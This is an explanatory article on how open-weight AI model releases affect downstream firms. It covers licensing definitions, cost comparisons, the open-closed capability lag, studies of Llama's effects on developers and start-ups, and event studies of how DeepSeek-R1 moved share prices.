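# How open AI model releases affect the firms that build on them

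## Open model releases and the firms that build on them

In an open AI model release, a developer publishes a trained model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model, alter it and sell services built on it, within the terms of the licence. Meta, OpenAI, Amazon and the Chinese firms Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have all published weights. Other developers, such as Anthropic, sell access to their leading models and keep the weights private. The economic question is what a release does for the firms that build on the model and what it costs the firm that trained it.

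### From the developer to the end user

Few companies train their own general-purpose model, and most start from one that somebody else trained. The firm that trains the model and decides how to release it is the upstream developer, and a firm that adapts, hosts or uses the model is a downstream firm. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, give the example of the programming tool Cursor, which combines models from several developers with its own instructions and tools. A programmer who writes code in Cursor is the end user.

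Programmers pay Cursor, and Cursor pays for the models it calls, usually by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word. Cursor's software sends requests to a rented model and receives its output through a paid interface called an API. Running a trained model to get an output is called inference, and sellers quote its price per million tokens.

The OECD's *AI Openness* (2025), a primer for policymakers, separates a model's weights from the code that runs it, the code that trained it and the data it learned from. The developer chooses which of these to publish, and a licence sets what others may do with them. With the weights and the running code, a firm can use the model and train it further. To rebuild the model from scratch or check what went into it, the firm also needs the training code and some account of the data.

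### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

Releasing a model's weights is not enough to make it open-source under the definition written by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which also maintains the standard definition of open-source software. The AI definition requires that people be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study it, modify it and share it. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must supply the parameters (including weights), the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A developer that cannot share the data itself must still publish a complete description of it.

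Few developers meet this standard. The software organisation Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none that came with the data information OSI requires. Developers, journalists and many economists still use "open source" to mean that a model's weights can be downloaded. The OECD primer calls this usage misleading because weights are a product of training and contain no source code.

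Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a current open-weight model. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), Moonshot published the weights in early November on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, having previously offered the model only through its own apps and API. The nearest example of an open-source model in the strict sense is a national model that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers. According to Mozilla, the consortium released the weights, the data and the training code. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is closed, so customers cannot download it. They pay $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens to use it, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

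Openness varies within each group. Some closed models come with tools for adapting them, and some open weights come with restrictive terms. Amazon, for example, published its Ergo model in December 2026 under a licence it wrote itself.

### Who builds on a released model

Some downstream firms fine-tune existing models, meaning they train them further for a particular task. Xu and colleagues cite an August 2026 Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, though the count doesn't measure how many are used. Hosting firms run open-weight models on their own computers and sell access. When Moonshot released the earlier Kimi K2.6, Artificial Analysis (2026) found four hosting firms, Novita, Baseten, Fireworks and Parasail, selling access to it alongside Moonshot. Application firms such as Cursor sell finished products that use a model. Many other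 companies, such as banks, retailers and manufacturers, use models internally but don't sell AI.

One company can have several of these roles. Alibaba gives away Qwen's weights and charges customers to run Qwen on its cloud. Amazon trains Ergo, sells access to it through its Bedrock service, and tests it on work from its own retail and chip-design businesses.

### One firm's choice

Suppose a forty-person company sells software that reads insurance claims and drafts replies. Each month the company feeds a billion tokens of claims into a model and gets back 100 million tokens of drafts.

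A company that uses 1 billion input tokens and 100 million output tokens a month would pay $12,000 for Claude Fable 5.2 at list prices of $8 and $40 per million tokens. It would pay $3,000 for Kimi K3.1 Pro at Moonshot's prices of $2 and $10. Much of that difference comes from comparing a top model with a cheaper one. Willison (2026) points out in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the closed GPT-6.1 Sol costs exactly the same as Kimi. Openness increases the number of possible sellers. If Moonshot raises its price, another host can offer the same weights, and the company's prompts and quality tests should carry over with little rework.

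The third option is to download Kimi and run it. The company would no longer pay per token, but the model has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at four bits each, they fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a single AI chip holds, so the company needs a large server and people to maintain it. If that costs $50,000 a month, the company would need about seventeen times its present traffic before running its own copy became cheaper than the $3,000 rental. A smaller model would lower that threshold a lot. Many firms still run their own copies when, by this calculation, renting would be cheaper. In *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*, Gupta describes businesses that pay more to host Ergo themselves because their data then stays with them.

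The three arrangements also give the company different powers:

| | Rented closed model | Hosted open model | Own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the price of use | The developer | Competing hosts | Suppliers of servers and power |
| Can the company alter the weights? | Only through tools the developer offers | Yes, if the host will run the altered version | Yes |
| Where the claims data goes | To the developer or its cloud partner | To the host | Nowhere |
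| Who can withdraw the model | The developer | The host, though another may step in | Nobody, while the company keeps to the licence |
| Who trains the next version | The developer | The developer | The developer |

A downloaded model keeps working indefinitely, but it does not improve, and its developer has no duty to publish a successor. Meta published its Llama weights through 2025, then launched Muse Spark in April 2026 with no weights to download. By December, Amazon's benchmark comparisons included a model called Muse Spark Open among the open-weight models. A company that had planned its product around Meta's releases could not have foreseen either step.

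Few firms choose once and for all. Among developers in Mozilla's 2026 survey who used either kind of model, half used both.

### What a release can change

Five outcomes matter for the claims company and firms like it. Adoption is whether firms use the model, and how heavily. Product entry is the launch of products or companies that would not otherwise have existed. Pricing covers what downstream firms pay for models and what they charge their own customers. Innovation means new methods and inventions, including improvements to the model itself. Dependence is the cost and delay a firm would face if it had to replace a model or lost access to its successors. Dependence can grow even when the weights are free, because a team that spends a year learning how one model behaves would lose some of the value of that knowledge by switching.

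Spillovers are benefits that other firms get without paying the developer. But the developer loses control once the weights are public. It can no longer charge every user, direct or restrict what they do, push out an update or withdraw the model. A licence preserves some legal control, but in practice, as the OECD notes, removing an open model after release or adding safeguards to it later may be difficult.

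### Why cause is hard to establish

Comparing the number of AI products before and after a release is not a reliable way to measure its effect, because developers choose what to release and when with their own business in mind. A firm that trails the leaders has more reason to give a model away than one with strong demand from paying customers, so open and closed models differ in more than openness. Firms that adopt open weights are also more likely than others to have engineers who can run them, and such firms might have launched more products anyway.

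The effect of releasing a model's weights is hard to separate from the effects of other changes made at about the same time. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 11 points above its predecessor, Kimi K3, on the general capability index that Artificial Analysis used in October, and that Moonshot cut the price by a third. Moonshot released the weights twelve days after the launch. Any growth in Kimi's customer numbers that autumn could have come from the better model, the lower price or the option to download the weights. The twelve-day gap helps a little in separating these causes, since nobody could have been running a downloaded copy before 4 November. But Moonshot had announced the date in advance, and some firms may have signed up early because they knew the weights were coming.

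Economists have two standard ways of getting closer to an answer. Difference-in-differences compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar group that the event did not touch. Imagine a release that is useful for programming and useless for editing photographs. Among 100 makers of programming tools, 10 launched an AI product in the six months before it and 18 in the six months after. Among 100 makers of photo software the count went from 9 to 12. A plain before-and-after comparison would credit the release with 8 extra launches. The photo firms gained 3 with no help from the model, however, so the estimate becomes

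(18 − 10) − (12 − 9) = 5.

The estimate assumes that the two groups would have grown by the same amount without the release. Researchers can't observe this, but they can check whether the groups grew by similar amounts in earlier periods. Even if they did, if a closed programming model also improved in the same six months, the estimated effect of the open release would include the effect of that improvement.

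An event study uses share prices to estimate how a release affects companies. Suppose a software company's shares normally move 1.2% for each 1% move in the market. If the market falls 1% on the day of a release, the company's shares would be expected to fall 1.2%. If they instead rise 0.8%, the unexplained part, called the abnormal return, is 0.8 − (−1.2) = 2.0%. For a company worth $5 billion, that is $100 million more in market value than expected. A single company is weak evidence, because if its shares typically move 1.5% on an ordinary day, a 2% move is not unusual. Averaging over 25 such companies cuts the typical error to 0.3% if their random movements are unrelated, but that assumption is optimistic for software firms on the same day.

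An event study works only if the event surprises investors. A study of Kimi K3.1 Pro centred on 4 November would probably find no effect on share prices, since investors had known the release date since October. The method also cannot be used on most of the start-ups that build on open models, because they have no share price.

### How far open models trail closed ones in late 2026

The value of an open model to a downstream firm depends on how it compares with the models the firm could rent instead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the public closed models with a score of 368 on a progress index from Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, which a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Ergo, the best American open-weight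 model, scored 323 and lagged by 177 days. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released, and it grows daily until a better open model appears.

Three months is at the low end of recent estimates. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026, up from three in the years before. It counts an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. Requiring the open model to score strictly higher would have raised the figure to six months. The lag can also be longer in particular fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber skills in October 2026. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had earlier found four to seven.

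The gap between open and closed models is wider on tests whose questions are secret, which is more worrying for a firm that chooses models by leaderboard. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on the forum LessWrong, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. One plausible reason, which Epoch AI also mentions, is that open-weight developers tune their models harder towards the public tests. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its main index in late October so that 60% of it rests on private test sets or held-out answers, the gap between the best closed model and Kimi K3.1 Pro grew from 3 points to 12. Secrecy may not explain the whole increase, because the new version also added science tasks on which Kimi is weak. Claude Fable 5.2 came out the following month and scored 65 on the index, 19 points above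 Kimi's October result.

Amazon's figures show the same pattern within a single announcement. On DeepSWE, a common programming benchmark, Amazon (2026) scored Kimi K3.1 Pro at 77.9 and the closed Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.3. On tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which it had kept out of training, Opus scored 85.3 and Kimi 58.6. Amazon's own model, Ergo, scored 65.4 on those tasks, but its lead over Kimi deserves some suspicion because Amazon also set the tasks. The closed models have no such advantage, and the previous generation, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 55.3 and 40.8, both below Kimi's score. If that generation already drafted replies to insurance claims well enough, the forty-person company loses little by moving to open weights.

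## Meta's Llama and the developers who adapted it

Meta published its first Llama language model on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta recommended small models as easier to retrain for particular products, but the licence ruled out commercial use, so nobody could yet lawfully sell a product built on Llama. Meta granted access case by case, and its *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) invited applications from academics and from people in government, civil society and industrial research laboratories. About a week after the release, somebody posted the weights on a public message board, which let anyone willing to ignore the licence run the model without asking Meta.

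Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023. Unlike the first model, for which Meta had received more than 100,000 access requests, it was free for commercial use as well as research, subject to some licence conditions (Meta, 2023). Meta published the weights of a base version and a conversational one, and customers could also use the model through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds.

*Llama 2* (2023), the technical paper released with the model, argues that open release "eliminates barriers to entry" for small businesses that want to build text-generation applications. Meta had an obvious interest in making this claim, but economists can test it. If it is right, more people should have worked with language models after the releases, and some of that work should have led to products and companies. Most of the evidence is about whether more people worked with the models.

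### Activity on GitHub after the first Llama

Habibi (2025), a paper on why companies give advanced models away, tests whether the first Llama affected activity on GitHub, the website where programmers store and share code. It compares the change in activity among about 6,400 language model researchers with the change among some 4,800 contributors to 20 software projects outside AI. Contributions on GitHub include commits, which are saved changes to a project's code, as well as proposals to change somebody else's project and reports of faults, so the count reflects effort and discussion as well as finished code.

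Relative to the comparison group, the researchers' activity rose by 40% to 140%, depending on the estimate. A researcher who would otherwise have made 10 contributions in a month made 14 to 24. Even a 40% increase is large for a model that was released under a research licence and that people had to apply to use.

Llama's effect is hard to isolate because OpenAI launched ChatGPT twelve weeks before Llama and GPT-4 eighteen days after it. Both launches gave language-model researchers reasons to work harder that did not apply to people maintaining ordinary software, so the comparison group can't remove their influence. If excitement over ChatGPT would have raised the researchers' activity by 40% without Llama, then Llama's effect would be zero at the bottom of Habibi's range and 71% instead of 140% at the top (2.4 ÷ 1.4 = 1.71). Habibi ran a check for GPT-4 and does not make a firm causal claim,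 which seems right. A sharper test would have compared researchers whose applications Meta approved early with those who had to wait, although the leak of the weights would have blurred that comparison too.

Habibi also found no clear rise in public commits by industry researchers, the people in the sample closest to a downstream firm. The licence may have kept them away, since their employers could not sell what they built. Or they may have worked with Llama in private repositories, which a study of public activity would miss. These explanations have opposite implications for downstream firms, and we cannot distinguish them using public commits alone.

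An earlier release gives a better idea of what outside developers can contribute. In August 2022 the start-up Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from text. DreamBooth, a method for teaching such a model to draw a particular person or object, at first needed more memory than a home computer's graphics card has. Latent Space's *How Open Source is eating AI* describes how engineers cut the requirement. An Amazon employee from Singapore and an engineer in India did most of the work, with help from a third engineer in Italy. The first two had no connection with the team that invented the method. By 8 October DreamBooth needed only 8 gigabytes, at a time when consumer cards had 6 to 12. The engineers could do this because they had the weights and could change the training process. This is a single success story, picked by enthusiasts, but it shows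 how a release can lead to further cuts in the cost of adaptation after the developer has finished its own work.

### Why free text models sent developers elsewhere

Wu, Lin and Li (2025), in *Foundation Models and AI Innovation*, studied what developers on Hugging Face did after Llama 2, comparing those who had been making text-generation models with those who had been making other kinds. Although Llama 2 gave the first group a better starting point for text models, they shifted their efforts out of text generation and into fields where free models had not yet made the work so common.

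Wu and colleagues call the release a commoditization shock. A commodity is a good, like wheat or petrol, that buyers regard as much the same whoever sells it, so a seller can't charge extra for their own version. Before Llama 2, a developer with a good text model had something that few others could produce. Once Meta had given everybody the same strong base model, rivals could reach similar quality by fine-tuning it instead of building their own, and many more people could afford to do that. As they did, the models became more alike and each was worth less to its maker. Skill in text generation was still useful, but it no longer set a developer apart.

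Suppose customers spend $1 million a year on specialised text models, the sellers share it equally, and each must spend $200,000 a year to make a competitive model. Five sellers can cover their costs. If a free base model cuts the cost to $20,000, the market has room for fifty sellers, each taking in $20,000. The forty-five newcomers benefit, as do customers, who have ten times the choice, but the original five each lose 90% of their revenue. If image models still cost $200,000 to make and bring each of their five sellers $200,000, a text developer who can work on images has good reason to switch.

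Most developers on Hugging Face give their models away, so they often compete for attention and reputation. *Racing to Release* (2026) describes how a prominent base model on the site draws many derivatives in a short period, and suggests that developers may feel pressure to publish quickly to be noticed. The fiftieth adaptation of Llama 2 is likely to get less attention than the fifth, however good it is.

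Wu and colleagues found that experienced developers reallocated their work and narrowed its scope, which they interpret as an effort to stay distinct from other developers. Less experienced developers tried a wider range of applications. This difference makes sense if established developers know a particular area deeply and newcomers have no position to defend. When each attempt takes fewer resources, newcomers can make several and see what works.

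For firms that sold text models, the same release looked like a threat. Smith, a reporter for the European start-up news site Sifted, wrote in the summer of 2023 that Llama 2 would probably matter much more to Stability AI and the French company Mistral than OpenAI's new business version of ChatGPT would. The two were Europe's best-funded companies in the field, and both had raised money to commercialise their own models. Meta was now giving one away, which may have removed the barrier to entry that their investors had paid for.

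### Did Llama 2 cause the shift?

ChatGPT's launch is less likely to distort Wu and colleagues' results than Habibi's. ChatGPT was more than seven months old by July 2023, so much of the initial excitement came before the Llama 2 release they study. But eight days after Llama 2, Stability AI published the weights of SDXL, a much improved successor to Stable Diffusion. Some text developers may have switched to images because images had become more interesting, and would have done so even if Meta had released nothing. The difference between experienced and newer developers is harder to explain this way, since SDXL was available to both.

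The comparison group raises another problem. The release affected it too, because the developers leaving text generation moved into its fields. Imagine that 100 text developers published 10 image models in the half-year before the release and 20 in the half-year after. Over the same period 100 image developers went from 50 to 45, because the new arrivals made their field more crowded. The estimate would be

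(20 − 10) − (45 − 50) = 15,

although the text developers published only 10 more image models than before. If the arrivals instead brought useful ideas and the image developers went up to 55, the estimate would be 5. So the direction of the finding is more believable than any exact size would be.

Some of the developers who "left" text generation may also have continued to build on Llama. LLaVA, a 2023 model that answers questions about pictures, combines image-processing software with a language model descended from Llama. A developer who switched from publishing chat models to publishing models like LLaVA would appear to have moved into a less commoditized field, but would also be building on Meta's release more ambitiously than before. In that case, the shift would be partly a flight from competition and partly the kind of downstream innovation that Meta had promised. The second explanation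 gives much more reason to think that downstream firms gain.

### A repository is not a product

Both studies count what developers put on public websites, in folders called repositories. Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 2 million public models and 13 million users in 2025. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* links fine-tuned models to their parents across 1.86 million models on the site, and finds family trees that differ widely in size and structure. Many entries are adaptations or compressed copies of other models. One volunteer can publish the same model at eight levels of compression, which adds eight repositories to the total but no new uses.

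Developers publish many models, but only a small share are widely used. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024) examined about 348,000 model repositories on Hugging Face and found that more than 70% had no downloads, while 1% accounted for 99% of downloads. A release could therefore double the number of derivatives with little effect on which models people use.

Public repositories overstate hobbyists' contribution and understate that of firms, and neither error is simple to correct. A firm that fine-tunes Llama 2 on its customers' insurance claims, for example, has good reason to keep the result private. It might earn millions from that model and never appear in the data.

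Counts of software projects have the same weakness. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* cites GitHub's count of more than 65,000 generative AI projects in 2023 as a sign of how fast the field was moving. That total was up 248% from the year before. But it includes projects that send requests to ChatGPT as well as those that run Llama, and ChatGPT was by far the better known of the two.

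### New products and companies

There is very little direct evidence that an open model release causes companies to form or products to launch. In June 2025 the economist Frank Nagle summarised a research review that Meta had commissioned from the Linux Foundation, an organisation that supports open-source projects. His summary, *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (Nagle, 2025), is enthusiastic about open models throughout, yet lists whether they directly foster more start-ups or patents as a question for future research. If a good study had shown that Llama created companies, Nagle would probably have mentioned it. A later project at Hong Kong Baptist University proposes to study Llama 3's arrival on Hugging Face, but it too looks at how developers behave on the site.

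The evidence about generative AI as a whole is much better. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) compares American industries where AI can do much of the work with industries where it can do less. After ChatGPT's release, the more exposed industries had 20% more start-up formation relative to the others. The new firms were smaller, but so many formed that employment in new firms in exposed industries still rose by 7%. The paper also distinguishes start-ups that use AI to run an otherwise ordinary business from those that sell something built on AI. The second group, which are downstream firms in the full sense, made up a growing share of start-ups. Their growth is consistent with released models lowering the cost of entry.

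Llama could explain very little of the 20% rise in the first months. The rise was already statistically significant in the first quarter of 2023, and the first Llama appeared only five weeks before that quarter ended, with a licence that barred commercial use. Stable Diffusion is a better candidate, since its weights were public from August 2022 and Bena and colleagues date the start of the generative AI era from its release. But programmers are among the most exposed workers in their data, and an image generator is of little use to a programmer. Their measure of exposure is also based on the tasks people bring to Claude, Anthropic's closed model. This is a sensible way to find out which jobs AI can help with, but it cannot distinguish a start-up that downloaded Llama 2 from one that rented GPT-4, and the effect kept growing while both were available.

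Two studies of product launches have the same limit, because neither separates the effects of open models from those of closed ones. Kim and Kang, in *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists*, examined more than 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where users vote on new products. Launches rose sharply after ChatGPT came out, mainly because of people working alone, but products made by teams continued to dominate the top of the rankings. *How Founder Expertise Shapes the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also studies first-time launches, and divides product categories by how much generative AI they use.

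It is hard to count the start-ups that exist because of Llama, partly because start-ups rarely have to disclose which model runs behind their product and can replace it in an afternoon without telling anyone. A researcher would need to know which ones used Llama at launch and which of those could not have launched without it. The second condition is harder to meet, because by July 2023 a founder with a credit card could already rent a capable model from OpenAI. An open release would have added a company only where renting was too expensive, where the data could not leave the company, or where the product required changes to the model's weights. Such cases surely exist, but nobody has counted them.

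### What ordinary open-source software did for new firms

For software in general, somebody has done the counting. Wright, Nagle and Greenstein (2023), in *Open Source Software and Global Entrepreneurship*, asked whether countries whose programmers take part in open-source projects go on to found more technology companies. The full version in Wright's doctoral dissertation covers 207 countries from 2000 to 2016. It takes the number of new ventures from Crunchbase, a database of companies, and measures participation by the commits of GitHub users who state where they live, which about half of them do. In simplified form, the main equation is

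log(ventures this year) = a + b × log(commits last year) + controls + year effect.

Because both quantities are in logarithms, b is the percentage rise in ventures that goes with a 1% rise in commits. The controls include income per head, population, internet access and the skill of the workforce, and the year effect accounts for worldwide booms and slumps. An earlier version of the study, *Open Source Software and Global Entrepreneurship* (Nagle and Greenstein, 2020), estimated b at between 0.1 and 0.5. In a country that founds 1,000 technology companies a year, 10% more commits would go with about 10 to 50 more companies the following year. The earlier version also found that a 1% rise in commits went with a 0.6% rise in the number of financing deals.

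Causation could easily run the other way, because start-ups employ programmers and programmers write open-source code. Wright and colleagues therefore used instrumental variables, factors that affect how much a country contributes to open source but don't otherwise affect how many companies it founds. They considered five, related to the cost of contributing or the demand for open-source software. Such factors are hard to find, since most things that make programming cheaper also make it cheaper to start a software company. In the published paper, they say only that they cannot reject a causal interpretation, which is more cautious than their wording in the earlier version. The estimates also depend on differences between countries, because conditions within each country changed too little over the period to be used alone.

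Even if the effect is real, it may not carry over to Llama, because commits measure participation. People who contribute to open-source software get better at programming, meet possible co-founders and learn what other people need. Wright and colleagues give reasons such as these for expecting new companies to follow. Downloading a finished model provides fewer of these benefits, although the engineers who improved DreamBooth together probably gained many of them. Wright and colleagues also considered why open source might have no effect. One reason was that competitors can use the same code, which is close to what Wu and colleagues later described on Hugging Face. For ordinary software, the benefits of open source seem to have outweighed this disadvantage.

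The older study is most useful for understanding which firms gain. Wright and colleagues tested whether open source makes up for a country's lack of money and skills or adds to what it already has. The evidence favoured the second, and they conclude that a country needs skilled people before it benefits. Bena and colleagues found nearly the reverse for generative AI, where new firms appeared in places with few specialised workers and little venture capital. Both results could hold if what matters is how a firm gets its technology. Renting a chatbot takes almost no engineering, but running and retraining a model's weights takes quite a lot. If that explanation is right, an open release would most help firms that already have engineers, and the small businesses Meta had in mind would benefit mainly when somebody else ran the model for them.

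## DeepSeek-R1 and the stock-market value of firms that use AI

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) claimed that R1 performed as well as o1, OpenAI's leading model of the same kind. It released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows firms to alter the model and sell what they build. It also released six smaller models for firms without the hardware to run R1, which has 671 billion parameters. It made these by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's output.

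Nobody has counted the start-ups that exist because of Llama, but share prices after R1 give a dollar estimate of what investors thought the release was worth to established firms that use AI.

### Why investors treated R1 as news about costs

DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview, according to Taboga's *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The forty-person insurance-claims company would have paid $769 a month for R1 and $21,000 a month for o1-preview.

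Training also looked cheap. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1's base model, V3, at $5.6 million, which Taboga compares with outside estimates of $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for the largest Llama 3.1. The comparison somewhat understates DeepSeek's spending. According to a Hoover Institution paper, DeepSeek itself said the figure covered only the final training run, so it excludes earlier research and failed experiments. Still, if a company could train and run a leading model at close to these costs, forecasts of how many chips the industry would buy were too high. The fund manager Vey-Sern Ling told Fortune that R1 could "potentially derail the investment case for the entire AI supply chain" (*DeepSeek shakes up stocks as traders fear for U.S. tech leadership*, 2025).

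Share prices took a week to react to DeepSeek-R1. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of online discussion, dates the peak of public attention to 27 January, by which time DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's American app store. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost $593 billion in market value that day, which Reuters' *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (2025) called the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street. DeepSeek had already published the $5.6 million figure in December, so investors must have been surprised partly by how much attention the company was now getting.

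### Zhao's study of American firms

Yue Zhao, an accounting researcher at Singapore Management University, studied whether R1 raised the value of companies that use generative AI. In *Open-source generative AI and firm value* (2026), Zhao found that American firms with high exposure to the technology, meaning they had adopted it or planned to, earned an abnormal return 1.2% higher than firms with low exposure.

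In a July 2025 draft of the study, Zhao (2025) describes searching the transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors, for terms such as "ChatGPT", "OpenAI" and "large language model". Zhao counted a firm as exposed if it mentioned such a term even once in 2023 or 2024. Walmart, for example, had described a search tool that could suggest Valentine's Day gifts. Of 3,474 firms, 733 were exposed. The sample excluded AI developers and makers of computers and chips because Zhao wanted to measure the effect on AI users.

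The event window ran for six trading days, from 21 to 28 January. For each day, Zhao predicted a firm's return from three things: the market's movement, the difference between small and large companies' returns, and the difference between companies whose shares were cheap and expensive relative to their book value. Adding up the daily abnormal returns gives the cumulative abnormal return, which Zhao then compared across firms:

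abnormal return = a + b × exposure + controls + industry effect + error.

Exposure is 1 or 0, so b is the extra return of an exposed firm. The industry effect means Zhao compares banks with banks and retailers with retailers. Without the industry effect and controls such as size and profitability, the gap between exposed and unexposed firms was 2.3%, so about half of it reflected other differences between them.

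The draft includes several sensible checks. Firms that had talked only about older kinds of AI did not gain, and neither did firms that had talked about tariffs, another big subject that January. Exposed firms had no significant advantage in the six trading days before the window.

The timing within the window makes it harder to attribute the whole gap to R1. When Zhao counted only 24 to 28 January, the gap was 0.7 percentage points. This implies that roughly 0.5 of the 1.2 points came in the first three days, before the sell-off and most of the publicity. Some well-informed investors may have understood R1 early. But on 21 January OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American AI data centres, which could also have lifted the same shares.

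### What a 1.2% gain is worth

For a company worth $1 billion, a 1.2% gain is $12 million. The draft's standard error gives a 95% range of roughly 0.3% to 2.1%, or $3 million to $21 million. The range should probably be wider, because similar companies' shares tend to move together and the standard errors do not account for that.

Zhao's draft estimates a total gain of $200.4 billion by multiplying 1.2% by the $16.7 trillion combined value of the exposed firms. That is likely too high. The regression weights every firm equally, but large firms account for most of the $16.7 trillion, and the estimate for the larger half of the sample was only 0.7% and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Using 0.7% would give a total of about $117 billion.

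Both totals measure a change in investors' expectations about one group of firms relative to another. They do not measure money saved, products launched or use of R1, and they exclude unlisted companies. They could also miss a real benefit. If R1 saved all insurers the same amount and competition forced them to pass the savings on, policyholders would be better off but insurers' shares would barely move. Free text models on Hugging Face created the same problem for their makers, while here it affects the firms that use the models.

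### Firms short of money and firms with secrets

The 2026 version reports larger effects for financially constrained firms and for firms with proprietary information to protect. The first result makes sense if cost was holding firms back. In the draft, the gap between exposed and unexposed firms was 2.2 percentage points wider among younger firms than among older ones, and 2.5 points wider among firms whose accounts suggested they would struggle to raise money.

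The second result is that exposure had a larger effect on firms likely to be reluctant to send trade secrets or customer records to an outside developer. These firms could run R1 on their own computers instead. Zhao's draft has no direct measure of this reluctance, so it uses three stand-ins. The effect was 2.4 points larger for firms with close competitors, 2.0 points larger for firms that spent heavily on research, and 3.6 points larger for firms in business and personal services, which tend to hold a lot of customer data.

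Exposed firms outside business and personal services made up half of the exposed group and gained only 0.2%, which is indistinguishable from zero. The headline gain therefore came mainly from business and personal services, and the business-services category includes most software companies. Investors who sold chip shares on 27 January may have bought software shares because they were the obvious other way to invest in AI, without considering any firm's trade secrets.

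### What happened to the firms afterwards

The exposed firms kept their gains. Over the next 20 trading days, their abnormal returns were another 2.2% higher than those of other firms, according to the draft. This suggests the initial gains were not just a brief burst of excitement. But investors should not need a month to price in one model, so other AI news probably contributed to the later difference.

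In earnings calls up to mid-April 2025, managers of exposed firms were 11.5 percentage points more likely to report using or planning to use DeepSeek or the open models that followed it. Zhao's search of the firms' public GitHub code is better evidence of adoption, because managers who had spent two years talking about ChatGPT would naturally talk about DeepSeek next. Exposed firms were 2.4 percentage points more likely to have built DeepSeek into that code. Analysts also raised their profit forecasts for exposed firms, and press coverage became more favourable, though the statistical evidence for both is weak.

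### Chinese firms gained in a different order

Zhao found a larger effect among Chinese firms, about 2.1% in the draft. Between March and July 2025, Zhao also asked 925 of them about DeepSeek on public investor platforms. About 23% said they had deployed it, and 32% said they planned to. Baoshan Iron & Steel, for instance, said its parent company had installed the full R1 on its own premises and connected it to a model for steelmaking. Because investors could read the replies, firms had some incentive to sound enthusiastic.

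A narrower study gives reason for caution about how long such gains last. Li, in *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch*, followed 152 listed Chinese companies in the AI business and reported these average cumulative abnormal returns:

| Trading days after release | 99 application firms | 38 computing-power firms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +4.9% | +15.1% |
| 15 | −0.5% | +19.2% |
| 20 | −1.4% | +28.7% |

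The application firms, in fields such as education, healthcare and finance, most closely resemble Zhao's AI users, and they lost their gains within a month. Li suggests that investors came to doubt how soon these firms could make money from the technology.

The long-window results, however, depend on the choice of index. Li first measured returns against an index of 300 large Chinese companies, then against a broader index of 1,000. Over 20 days, the change turned an average gain of 3.6% for the whole sample into a loss of 4.2%. Li still calls the findings robust, which is hard to accept beyond the first ten days, when the sample shows a gain against both indices. The significance tests also treat each day of a company's returns as a separate observation, so they make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

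Among Chinese firms, suppliers of computing power did best, which Li attributes to unmet demand for computing. ChatGPT was unavailable in China, and R1 suddenly gave thousands of firms there a good domestic model that they needed machines to run. In America, suppliers of computing power did worst, as investors saw R1 as a reason to expect fewer chip orders.

### How value moves along the chain

The American losses extended well beyond Nvidia. On 27 January Broadcom fell 17.4% and Marvell 19.1%, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff*. *Silicon Disruption* (2025), an event study of American semiconductor shares, also found a significant negative reaction. In Zhao's draft, 217 AI developers and hardware companies lost an average of 4.6% over the six-day window.

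Suppose an application firm takes in $10 million a year from its customers and pays $4 million to rent a closed model. The model's developer spends $2 million of that on computing. Then an equally good open model appears, and a hosting firm offers it for $1 million, of which $0.7 million goes on computing. Ignoring other costs, the $10 million divides as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
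| Application firm | $6.0m | $9.0m |
| Model developer or host | $2.0m | $0.3m |
| Computing suppliers | $2.0m | $0.7m |

The application firm gains $3 million, and its suppliers together lose the same amount. The firm may not keep that gain, since its rivals can rent the same open model and cut their prices. The computing suppliers' loss may not last either. If cheaper AI leads customers to use three times as much of it, spending on computing rises to $2.1 million, slightly more than at the start.

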